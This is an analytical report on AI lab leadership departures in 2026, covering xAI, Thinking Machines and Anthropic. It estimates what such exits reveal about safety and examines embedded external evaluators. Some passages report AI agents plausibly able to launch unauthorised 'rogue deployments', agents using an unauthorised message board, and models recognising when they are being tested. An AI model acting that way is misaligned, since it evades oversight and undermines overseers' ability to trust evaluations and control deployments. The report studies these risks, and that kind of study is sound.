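Other labs also lost leaders in 2026. Every founder of xAI except Elon Musk left, OpenAI hired back several people who had helped start Thinking Machines, and more than 100 million people saw one researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Only some of the people involved said they had left because they no longer trusted their lab, though each case could look that way to outsiders.

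### The founders of xAI

Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders. Tony Wu, who led work on reasoning, announced his exit on February 9, 2026, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, followed a day later. Their exits meant that half of the 12-person founding team had left, Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*. Ba thanked Musk and promised to "continue to stay close as a friend of the team".

Musk's version was less friendly. He wrote that he had reorganised xAI to "improve speed of execution", which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people" (Fortune, 2026). He also told staff that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones, according to Babu and Hu of Reuters. He did not say in either remark whether he meant Ba and Wu.

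The farewells don't show whether the departures were voluntary, since someone Musk had pushed out would still have good reason to stay on friendly terms with him. Ba and Wu gave no reason for leaving. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk Loses Half of his xAI Founding Team* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Ba resigned after tension over demands to improve xAI's model. That would fit a resignation under pressure, which is hard to classify as either forced or voluntary.

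In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). If he thought the founders had built the company badly, he had a motive to remove them, but people who have spent three years on a failing project also have a motive to leave. Nine of the 11 co-founders had left by mid-March, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026). The last two left before the month ended, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The table draws on these reports, and a dash means that they give neither a reason nor a destination.

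| Founder | When they left | Reported reason or destination |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | — |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | February 2026 | — |
| Jimmy Ba | February 2026 | Tension over the model's performance |
| Toby Pohlen, Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai | By mid-March 2026 | — |
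| Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen | Late March 2026 | — |

For xAI's founders, unlike most groups of staff, outsiders know how many people could have left, so they can calculate a turnover rate. Between mid-2023 and the end of January 2026, the 11 founders worked at the company for about 25 years in total, and four of them left:

4 exits ÷ 25 years of service ≈ 16% a year

At that rate, the seven who remained would have produced about 0.2 exits over the next two months:

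7 founders × 16% a year × 2/12 of a year ≈ 0.2

In fact all seven left. The 16% is rough because it rests on only four exits, but even if the rate were several times higher, seven departures in two months would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Probably either something affected all seven at once or the first exits led to the later ones.

The most obvious shared event was the all-stock purchase of xAI by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, on February 2. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, and SpaceX was preparing to list on the stock market within months. Several people who left xAI were using money from the merger to start their own companies, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. A payout lets people act on plans or grievances they have had for years. But Musk's reorganisation came in the same weeks, so outsiders can't tell from the dates whether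 the merger or the reorganisation mattered more.

### What former staff said about safety at xAI

Two former employees gave The Verge a more worrying explanation. One said many people at xAI had become disillusioned with its chatbot, Grok, because of its sexual content and lack of safety standards. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes this person calling safety a "dead org" at the company. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship.

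Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. His answer is consistent with xAI having no separate safety team, and outsiders can't tell from it who at xAI, if anyone, is responsible for stopping an unsafe release.

Both former employees were anonymous, but outsiders could check part of their account against what Grok produced. In the summer of 2025 it praised Hitler on X, Musk's social network. Late that year X filled with sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent, some allegedly showing children. These failures are stronger evidence of poor testing than any founder's exit, and they happened while Ba still worked at xAI.

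A lawsuit also complicates the obvious interpretation of Ba's departure. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who now heads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, sued the company in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba, Kim's supervisor, flouted those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety.

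If Kim is right, Ba was blocking safety work while in charge of it, and outsiders who took Ba's exit as bad news for safety had it backwards. Kim is seeking damages, so he has an interest in this version, and xAI did not immediately respond to it. The Verge's source blamed Musk and Kim blames Ba, but both say xAI neglected safety, so outsiders can be more confident of that than of who was responsible. Calendars and emails could confirm when Kim's presentation was due, but not why Ba fired him.

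### Poached or dismissed: Thinking Machines

In January 2026, OpenAI hired Thinking Machines co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early member of the team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives two conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. Mira Murati, the chief executive of Thinking Machines, reportedly told staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, then a senior executive at OpenAI, told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

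Both accounts could be mostly true. Simo accepted that Murati had fired Zoph, and she said elsewhere that OpenAI had been preparing to hire him for several weeks. So Zoph had probably been talking to a competitor before he told Murati anything. Murati might have been referring to that when she called his conduct unethical, or she might have meant something unrelated. The exit was forced, but Zoph would probably have left within weeks anyway, so knowing that it was forced does little to help outsiders understand why Thinking Machines lost him.

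Each company also had a reason to prefer its own version. Murati could present a damaging loss as her own decision, and OpenAI could defend someone it had just hired. Neither company published any facts about the alleged misconduct, and nothing in either account concerned safety.

Two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, reportedly left the same week, and Guy also went to OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had gone to Meta late in 2025. In July 2026, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, according to Axios. She said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused position. Days later, *The Information* reported that she was rejoining OpenAI.

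A research job without a founder's duties is consistent with what Weng said she wanted, so taking one doesn't show that her health was only an excuse. Fear of dangerous AI is a much less likely motive because, according to the report, she was going to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which many safety researchers consider especially risky.

Thinking Machines is a useful comparison for the larger labs because it lost several leading people within days while it had little to release. By January 2026 its only product was Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models, which was still in a limited trial. Its staff were very unlikely to be arguing over whether to launch a dangerous model, so a cluster of exits can happen without any dispute about safety.

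### How pay and equity produce clusters

Large companies can offer researchers more cash than a young lab can, and shares that are easier to sell. Kahn and Goldman reported that Google and Meta had given some researchers large blocks of shares that they could sell, sometimes within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about stock market listings in the next year or two. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the company's unclear product plans, but said this had eased by the time people left.

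One exit can also make the next more likely. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a researcher's shares in a startup will be worth $40 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A rival offers $15 million for certain. If the researcher thinks the startup has a 50% chance, staying is worth more on average:

50% × $40 million = $20 million

Then three colleagues leave and new investors hesitate, so the researcher lowers that chance to 30%:

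30% × $40 million = $12 million

The rival's offer is now the better one, even though the rival has not raised it and nothing about the startup's safety has changed. The effect could be stronger in practice, because most people prefer certain money to a gamble with the same average value.

Managers also take people with them. At OpenAI, Metz and Schoenholz were to report to Zoph, so the three moves look more like one decision to hire a team than three separate judgements about Thinking Machines. The former OpenAI researcher suggested that Simo saw a chance to disrupt Murati's fundraising, because investors dislike it when founders leave. If so, OpenAI had a reason to draw attention to the exits.

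Some clusters are coincidences. In one week in February, Tech Brew counted at least four prominent exits. Suppose 300 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are prominent enough for their exits to make the news, and each has a 16% chance of leaving in a given year, the rate for xAI's founders before the merger. That would produce an average of 48 newsworthy exits a year. Even if these exits were independent, a week with four or more would occur about once every 16 months.

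The 300 is a guess, and founders may not leave at the same rate as other senior staff. A lab could replace both figures by publishing how many people it employs in senior research and safety posts and how many left in the past year. Those numbers would be more useful to outsiders than a farewell message, and would not expose anyone's private reasons for leaving.

Competition for staff can weaken safety work even when nobody leaves over safety concerns. Axios noted that frequent moves interrupt research programmes and break up teams that depend on trust and shared knowledge. A safety team that loses its best people to higher pay is as short-staffed as one whose members resigned in protest. On the hiring side, an unnamed source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that newcomers were joining for the money and not for the company's mission.

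### Two loud resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon both spoke publicly about leaving. Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. He had led its safeguards research team since the team's launch in 2025, according to The American Bazaar. His letter warned of "interconnected crises" and of pressure "to set aside what matters most". He planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

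In one sentence that seemed to be about Anthropic itself, Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took him to be hinting at a gap between Anthropic's public statements about safety and its actions. He may have been, but he did not identify a decision, a model or a date in that sentence, and most people who have worked in a large organisation could say the same.

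Sharma's complaint was so vague that outsiders could easily connect it to whatever happened next. That same month, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Outsiders could decide that this was what Sharma had meant, but they could have decided the same about a rushed launch or a cut in the safety budget.

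Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His accusation was blunter: on September 8 he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first".

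Politicians responded within a day. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and that Representative Lori Trahan urged Congress to act. Coxon had given a general warning, without accusing either lab of a particular breach.

Anthropic did not respond as a company in the first days. It did not immediately reply to AFP, whose report BNN Bloomberg published as *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), and The Next Web found no corporate response either. Two of its senior researchers did respond, and both largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, though he considered the danger from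 current models low. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, said he was speaking only for himself and wrote that employees were more worried the more senior they were.

Their replies confirm Coxon's claim that people building AI fear it could cause human extinction, but outsiders already had good evidence of that fear. Nolan pointed to a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger and Marks added to this by voicing the fear openly while still employed at Anthropic, a leading lab. That reflects well on the company's candour, or at least on its tolerance of candid staff.

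In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon gave a milder account of Anthropic's conduct than he had in his post. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He had worked there for only four months, and not on a safety team, so he could have missed a lot. Even so, anyone who cited his resignation as proof that Anthropic had already cut corners was claiming more than he did.

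He made one claim that outsiders could check, telling Axios that models now know when someone is testing them and think about it. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before he resigned, lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

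### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe caused by its models' misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intend) from very low to low. METR, which had also investigated OpenAI's agents, checked that judgement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their conclusions on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

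Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

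Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. The criticisms therefore deserve more trust than the praise, which Anthropic had little reason to block.

Coxon's remark about gambling with lives is compatible with METR's judgment that the risk was low, because METR was assessing the models that existed in July and Coxon was talking about where development was heading. METR's explanation even supports his worry. If limited ability was the main thing keeping the risk low, each more capable model would raise it unless the safeguards improved as well.

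A second review covered the part of Coxon's warning about self-improving AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR had seen extensive non-public data for this review and had the right to tell readers if Anthropic removed anything.

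Outsiders learned more about testing and monitoring at Anthropic from these two reviews than from the resignations. Sharma's letter gave no information about whether Anthropic's monitoring worked. Coxon's posts correctly described his colleagues' fears, but employees can be afraid whether their lab's safeguards are strong or weak.

### Signs that separate one explanation from another

A few facts, most of which become public within weeks, help to distinguish these departures.

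| Person | Destination | Timing and money | Post left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Ba, xAI | None announced in his farewell | Eight days after the SpaceX merger | Head of research and safety |
| Barret Zoph, Thinking Machines | OpenAI | After several weeks of recruitment by OpenAI | Co-founder |
| Lilian Weng, Thinking Machines | Reportedly OpenAI | Before any stock market listing | Co-founder |
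| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Planned to study poetry | Before the stock market listing | Head of safeguards research |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Left the industry | Two months before his shares vested | Pretraining researcher |

Where someone goes next is most informative when it conflicts with their suspected motive for leaving. Someone alarmed by the race to build powerful AI is unlikely to join another leading competitor unless they think it is much more careful. Coxon, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. Leaving the industry is more consistent with alarm, but it is also consistent with exhaustion or having enough money to stop working.

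Coxon's timing is good evidence that he was sincere. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four. Suppose that only 5% of people who quit for ordinary reasons go in the last two months before a large block of shares vests, while 20% of those who quit out of alarm do:

likelihood ratio = 20% ÷ 5% = 4

These figures are invented, and the ratio applies to his motive, not to whether Anthropic was unsafe. He also still held OpenAI shares, although he criticised that company just as harshly.

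The reverse inference, that someone who leaves after a payout left because of it, is much weaker. Ba left soon after a merger that made xAI's shares easier to value and perhaps to sell, but someone worried about safety might also wait for a payout before leaving. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares.

Kim's complaint is also more specific than Sharma's. Kim named a supervisor, a month and a cancelled opportunity to speak, while Sharma described a feeling about values. Outsiders can test Kim's account in court. Sharma may have seen something just as serious, but nobody can test his account until he or someone else gives an example.

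The public attention a departure gets is a poor guide to how much it changes safety staffing. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his exit left no safety post empty. Sharma's exit did leave one empty, and Ba's may have left xAI with no one in charge of safety. In both of those cases, outsiders should ask who took over the work, and with what staff, computing power and authority. When Toby Pohlen left xAI weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, its project to automate office work, the company reportedly paused the project. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a pause in safety work after a similar exit, because no customers are waiting for that work.

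## How far a departure should change an estimate of safety

Outsiders guessed at the reasons for almost every departure at OpenAI, xAI, Thinking Machines and Anthropic. The table compares their main guess in nine cases with what emerged later.

| Who left | Reason given | Main guess | What emerged | Bearing on safety | How good the guess was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2023 | Not candid with the board | A dangerous discovery | Directors distrusted what he told them, including about safety reviews | Candour, perhaps testing | Wrong |
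| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | A personally meaningful project | Personal interests | He had written a long memo against Altman and had been away from his team for six months | Unclear | Incomplete |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety had lost priority | OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously | Colleagues said his team got far less computing power than OpenAI had promised | Staff and computing power for one programme | Partly right, too broad |
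| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI, 2026 | Safety work should be closer to model development | OpenAI was cutting safety to release faster | Faster releases and admitted strain, but no direct evidence of cuts | Authority, direction unclear | Unproven |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Mishandled sensitive information | They leaked secrets, or OpenAI punished them for safety work | All three disputed the charge in detail, and OpenAI published no specifics | Perhaps candour | Unresolved |
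| Jimmy Ba, xAI, 2026 | None | xAI had lost a defender of safety | A former engineer alleged that Ba himself had blocked safety work | Testing and authority | Possibly backwards |
| Barret Zoph, Thinking Machines, 2026 | "Unethical conduct" | Misconduct or poaching | OpenAI had been recruiting him for weeks | None known | Poaching at least partly right |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Anthropic's conduct fell short of its safety claims | No decision, model or date | Unknown | Untestable |
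| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Labs are gambling with people's lives | Anthropic had already cut corners | Coxon said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up | Fear about future models | Too strong |

Outsiders were better at sensing a conflict than at working out what it was about. Altman's directors had stopped trusting him, and Leike had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders. But people tended to guess something bigger than the evidence later supported. For example, they suspected a discovery that threatened humanity, while the evidence pointed to misleading statements about safety reviews. Most of what emerged came from lawsuits, reporters' sources and the people who had left, and little came from the companies.

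Some of these departures required more guesswork than others. Leike and Coxon gave their reasons, so outsiders had to decide how far to believe those reasons and how widely to apply them. Ba gave none, so outsiders had to guess both the motive and what it meant for safety. Even if they guessed the motive correctly, they could still draw the wrong conclusion about safety, because a lab may become safer when it loses someone who was obstructing safety work.

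### One worked estimate

If a lab's head of safety leaves and the announcement is too vague to check, an outsider may want to know the probability that safety conditions at the lab are materially worse than the lab says. For example, the safety team might have lost the power to delay a release while the lab still publicly says the team has it. The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them at frontier labs.

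Before the exit, the outsider puts the probability at 20%. Call a year in which conditions are materially worse than the lab says a bad year, and any other year an ordinary one. Suppose a head of safety leaves with a vague explanation in 40% of bad years and 25% of ordinary ones. Then:

likelihood ratio = 40% ÷ 25% = 1.6

odds before the exit = 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25

odds after the exit = 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.40

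probability after the exit = 0.40 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 29%

Counting years gives the same answer. Of 100 such years, 20 are bad, and 8 of those include a vague exit. The other 80 are ordinary, and 20 of those include one. So 8 of the 28 years with a vague exit are bad. The exit raises the probability of a bad year from 20% to about 29%, so conditions are still probably as good as the lab says.

A year without such an exit is also evidence. It happens in 60% of bad years and 75% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 0.8, which lowers the probability of a bad year from 20% to about 17%.

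Suppose the lab's head of testing also leaves without a clear reason. If the two exits have separate causes, the second multiplies the odds by another 1.6, to 0.64, and the probability rises to about 39%. But if one reorganisation pushed both people out, the second exit was likely after the first whatever state the lab was in. It might then multiply the odds by only 1.1, which raises the probability to about 31%.

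Treating connected departures as independent evidence causes a larger error when more people leave. Seven founders left xAI within two months, probably for connected reasons. Someone who started at 20% and gave each exit a likelihood ratio of 1.6 would end at 87%. Giving the first exit a ratio of 1.6 and each of the other six 1.1 would lead to about 41%.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

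| Input | Original value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the exit | 20% | 5% gives 8% | 50% gives 62% |
| Vague exits in bad years | 40% | 30% gives 23% | 60% gives 38% |
| Vague exits in ordinary years | 25% | 10% gives 50% | 40% gives 20% |

The starting probability has the largest effect on the final estimate. Two people who read the same announcement and agree on what a vaguely explained departure means can still end up at 8% and 62%, and they would have disagreed almost as much before reading it. Comparing their other evidence about the lab would help them more than arguing over the announcement's wording.

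The estimate also depends heavily on how often vague exits happen in ordinary years. If the rate is 10%, one such exit makes trouble as likely as not, but if it is 40%, the exit shouldn't change the estimate at all. Outsiders could narrow this rate down by counting vague exits at labs with no known safety problem, although they would have to allow for undiscovered problems.

### Whether rates from listed companies carry over

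Finance researchers have studied thousands of departures, and there are only a handful of frontier labs, so it is tempting to borrow their figures.

There is a good case for applying the finance figures to labs. Labs and listed companies have similar reasons for vagueness, including fear of defamation suits, negotiated wording and privacy. Independent directors, like heads of safety, see internal information and have reputations to protect. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz found that trouble was slightly more common after such directors left unexpectedly. The figures might be too low for labs, since John, Liu and colleagues found that companies often disguised forced exits when investors knew little about the company.

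One reason not to borrow the figures is that the researchers counted financial and legal trouble, not safety conditions. Departure rates also differ. Rivals constantly recruit AI researchers, so well-run labs should lose more of them than an ordinary company loses directors. The push-out score would be particularly misleading, because a head of safety in their thirties who left after two years would get points for age and tenure, though neither is unusual in this industry.

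The objections rule out copying a rate, but outsiders can still use the finance research to check whether an estimate is of a sensible size. In that research, a surprise departure by a director had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would move a lab that starts at 20% to 23%.

There is also a rough upper limit on what silence can show. In exechange's count, 30.8% of announcements about departing chief executives gave no reason. If well-run labs were silent equally often when a leader left, and every badly run lab was silent, the ratio for silence would be:

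100% ÷ 30.8% ≈ 3.2

That would raise 20% to about 45%, assuming leaders leave both kinds of lab equally often. The limit would be higher if well-run labs explained more of their exits than the average listed company does. But badly run labs also give reasons, some of them false, so the true ratio should be well below the limit. The 1.6 in the worked example lies between these two figures, so it is plausible but unconfirmed.

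### Exits reach the news and people who stay do not

Journalists report that a head of safety has left. They have little reason to report that one has stayed for another year. Suppose 12 labs each have a head of safety, all 12 are having an ordinary year, and each has a 25% chance of a vague exit. The probability of at least one is:

1 − 0.75¹² ≈ 97%

Even if every lab's safety conditions were as good as it says, there would be three worrying exits on average, so someone who follows the whole industry would almost certainly read about one. The exit is still some evidence of a problem at the lab where it happened. But outsiders should also slightly lower the estimated chance of a problem at each lab whose head of safety stayed, which few people do because no news story prompts them to.

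Selection also affects the nine cases in the first table. Later evidence pointed to a specific weakness in safety in three of them (Altman, Leike and Ba), but one in three can't serve as a base rate for frontier labs. The cases are famous because they were dramatic. Much of the evidence about Altman and Ba also became public through lawsuits, and nobody has a reason to sue when a researcher leaves for better pay.

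Some selection works in the opposite direction, because a person who resigned over a suppressed test, signed a confidentiality agreement and said nothing would not appear in the table. Famous exits probably make labs look worse than they are, but nobody can say by how much.

### What people inside the labs have found

Incident reports and test results describe safety conditions more directly than a resignation does. In its account of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI revealed the warnings its staff had received, though it decided what to publish and when.

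Outside evaluators can give earlier warnings. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments hard to shut down.

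METR published this in May, the same month OpenAI's staff noticed agents using an unauthorised message board. The warning does not match that incident exactly, because those agents were taking part in a test, and one good warning does not show that METR's warnings are reliable. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers could not tell which lab to worry about most. Still, none of the year's departures gave outsiders a warning that specific.

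Tests of a finished model would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model, and testers cannot examine those by questioning the model. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the dates of the break-in support it.

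Both Anthropic and OpenAI have now agreed to admit embedded assessors. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

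Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI's programme is more restricted. In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the scope of a second project, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects the terms of all four.

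| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | Its first assessment covers only that run |
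| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks from early December) | It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI delivered less on its promise of assessors than Altman had described, but it did not withdraw the promise, which Korbak, Wang and Balesni had feared it would do. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks it plausibly meets a separate pledge that OpenAI made under a White House accord, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's.

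Limits on conversations matter most for learning what a departing employee knows. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts an assessor from Apollo Research, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they talk in any depth. An employee worried about a suppressed test might well stay quiet under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

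The announced aims of the four projects don't include finding out who at OpenAI can delay a release, or how many people and chips its safety teams have. The assessors will mostly produce evidence about testing and monitoring, so departures and reorganisations, though weak signs, will remain among the few public signs of changes in authority and staffing at OpenAI.

### Whether labs control this evidence too

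SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, however, a lab can end the arrangement, because it is voluntary.

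METR's disclosures support much of this. In its spring pilot, companies could withdraw silently before approving the use of their non-public information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR also admitted to leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

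The most serious example came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster.

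Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that, halfway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. At OpenAI in 2024, outsiders needed about half a dozen anonymous sources to learn that a safety team was short of computing power. An assessor with access to the records could have settled the same question at Anthropic.

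Even so, assessors have published things that a lab would have preferred to leave out. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk of the lab's models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but called the report's evidence inadequate. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

Access to private documents also allows a direct test of candour. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was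 not false, but it sounded more certain than the private one. No departure from Anthropic had revealed that difference.

How much a lab's control matters depends on whether readers can see the lab use it. For the earlier lab that starts at 20%, suppose an assessor would find a serious problem in 60% of bad years and 10% of ordinary ones (both figures are invented).

| What outsiders read | Likelihood ratio | Probability that conditions are materially worse |
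|---|---|---|
| A report of a serious problem | 60% ÷ 10% = 6 | 60% |
| A clean report that the lab could not alter | 40% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.44 | 10% |
| A clean report, where the lab secretly removes half of all serious findings | 70% ÷ 95% ≈ 0.74 | 16% |

If a lab can secretly edit an assessor's report, a clean report loses most of its power to reassure, because some clean reports will have had bad findings removed. A report that names a serious problem is no weaker. If the assessor may announce that the lab removed evidence important to the conclusions, readers can tell an edited report from a clean one. The right to describe redactions is therefore almost as useful as the right to publish without them. METR is allowed to describe redactions at Anthropic, as are Transluce and Apollo Research at OpenAI.

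That protects readers from mistaking an edited report for an unedited one, but it does not let them check the assessor's reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI is too young to give auditors a settled method, so experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. Readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust METR's judgement on a question where experts may disagree.

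Reports from embedded assessors are still better evidence than a vague departure, because assessors examine safety conditions directly and can say when the lab stopped them from doing so. In the example, a clean report that the lab could not alter would more than offset the vague exit, lowering the estimate from 29% to about 15%.

### One estimate, different decisions

An outsider who accepts the figure of 29% still has to decide what to do. Acting makes sense when its cost is less than the expected loss it avoids:

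probability × loss avoided if conditions are bad > cost of acting

Dividing both sides by the loss gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. The costs and losses below are invented, and each row uses its own unit.

| Decision | Cost | Loss avoided | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official sends the lab written questions | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| A job candidate asks who can delay a release | 1 | 20 | 5% |
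| A customer tests a second supplier | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| A job candidate turns down an offer | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| A customer moves all its work elsewhere | 2 | 3 | 67% |

The exit changes only the decision to test a second supplier, because only that decision has a threshold between 20% and 29%. The official and the candidate already had good reason to ask their questions. The exit alone is not enough reason for the candidate to turn down the job or for the customer to move all its work.

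A 29% chance of poor conditions is far less proof than an official would need to fine a lab or order it to stop a release. But an official with legal powers can demand the records showing who approved recent releases, which would be much better evidence than the departure.

An investor has to compare the estimate with the share price. If other investors have also moved from 20% to 29%, the price already reflects the change, and the investor gains nothing by selling. Suppose bad safety conditions would eventually reduce the company's value by 10%. A nine-point rise in the probability of those conditions then justifies a fall of about 0.9% in the share price. If the shares drop 8% on the news, an investor who thinks safety is the only thing at stake might sensibly buy.

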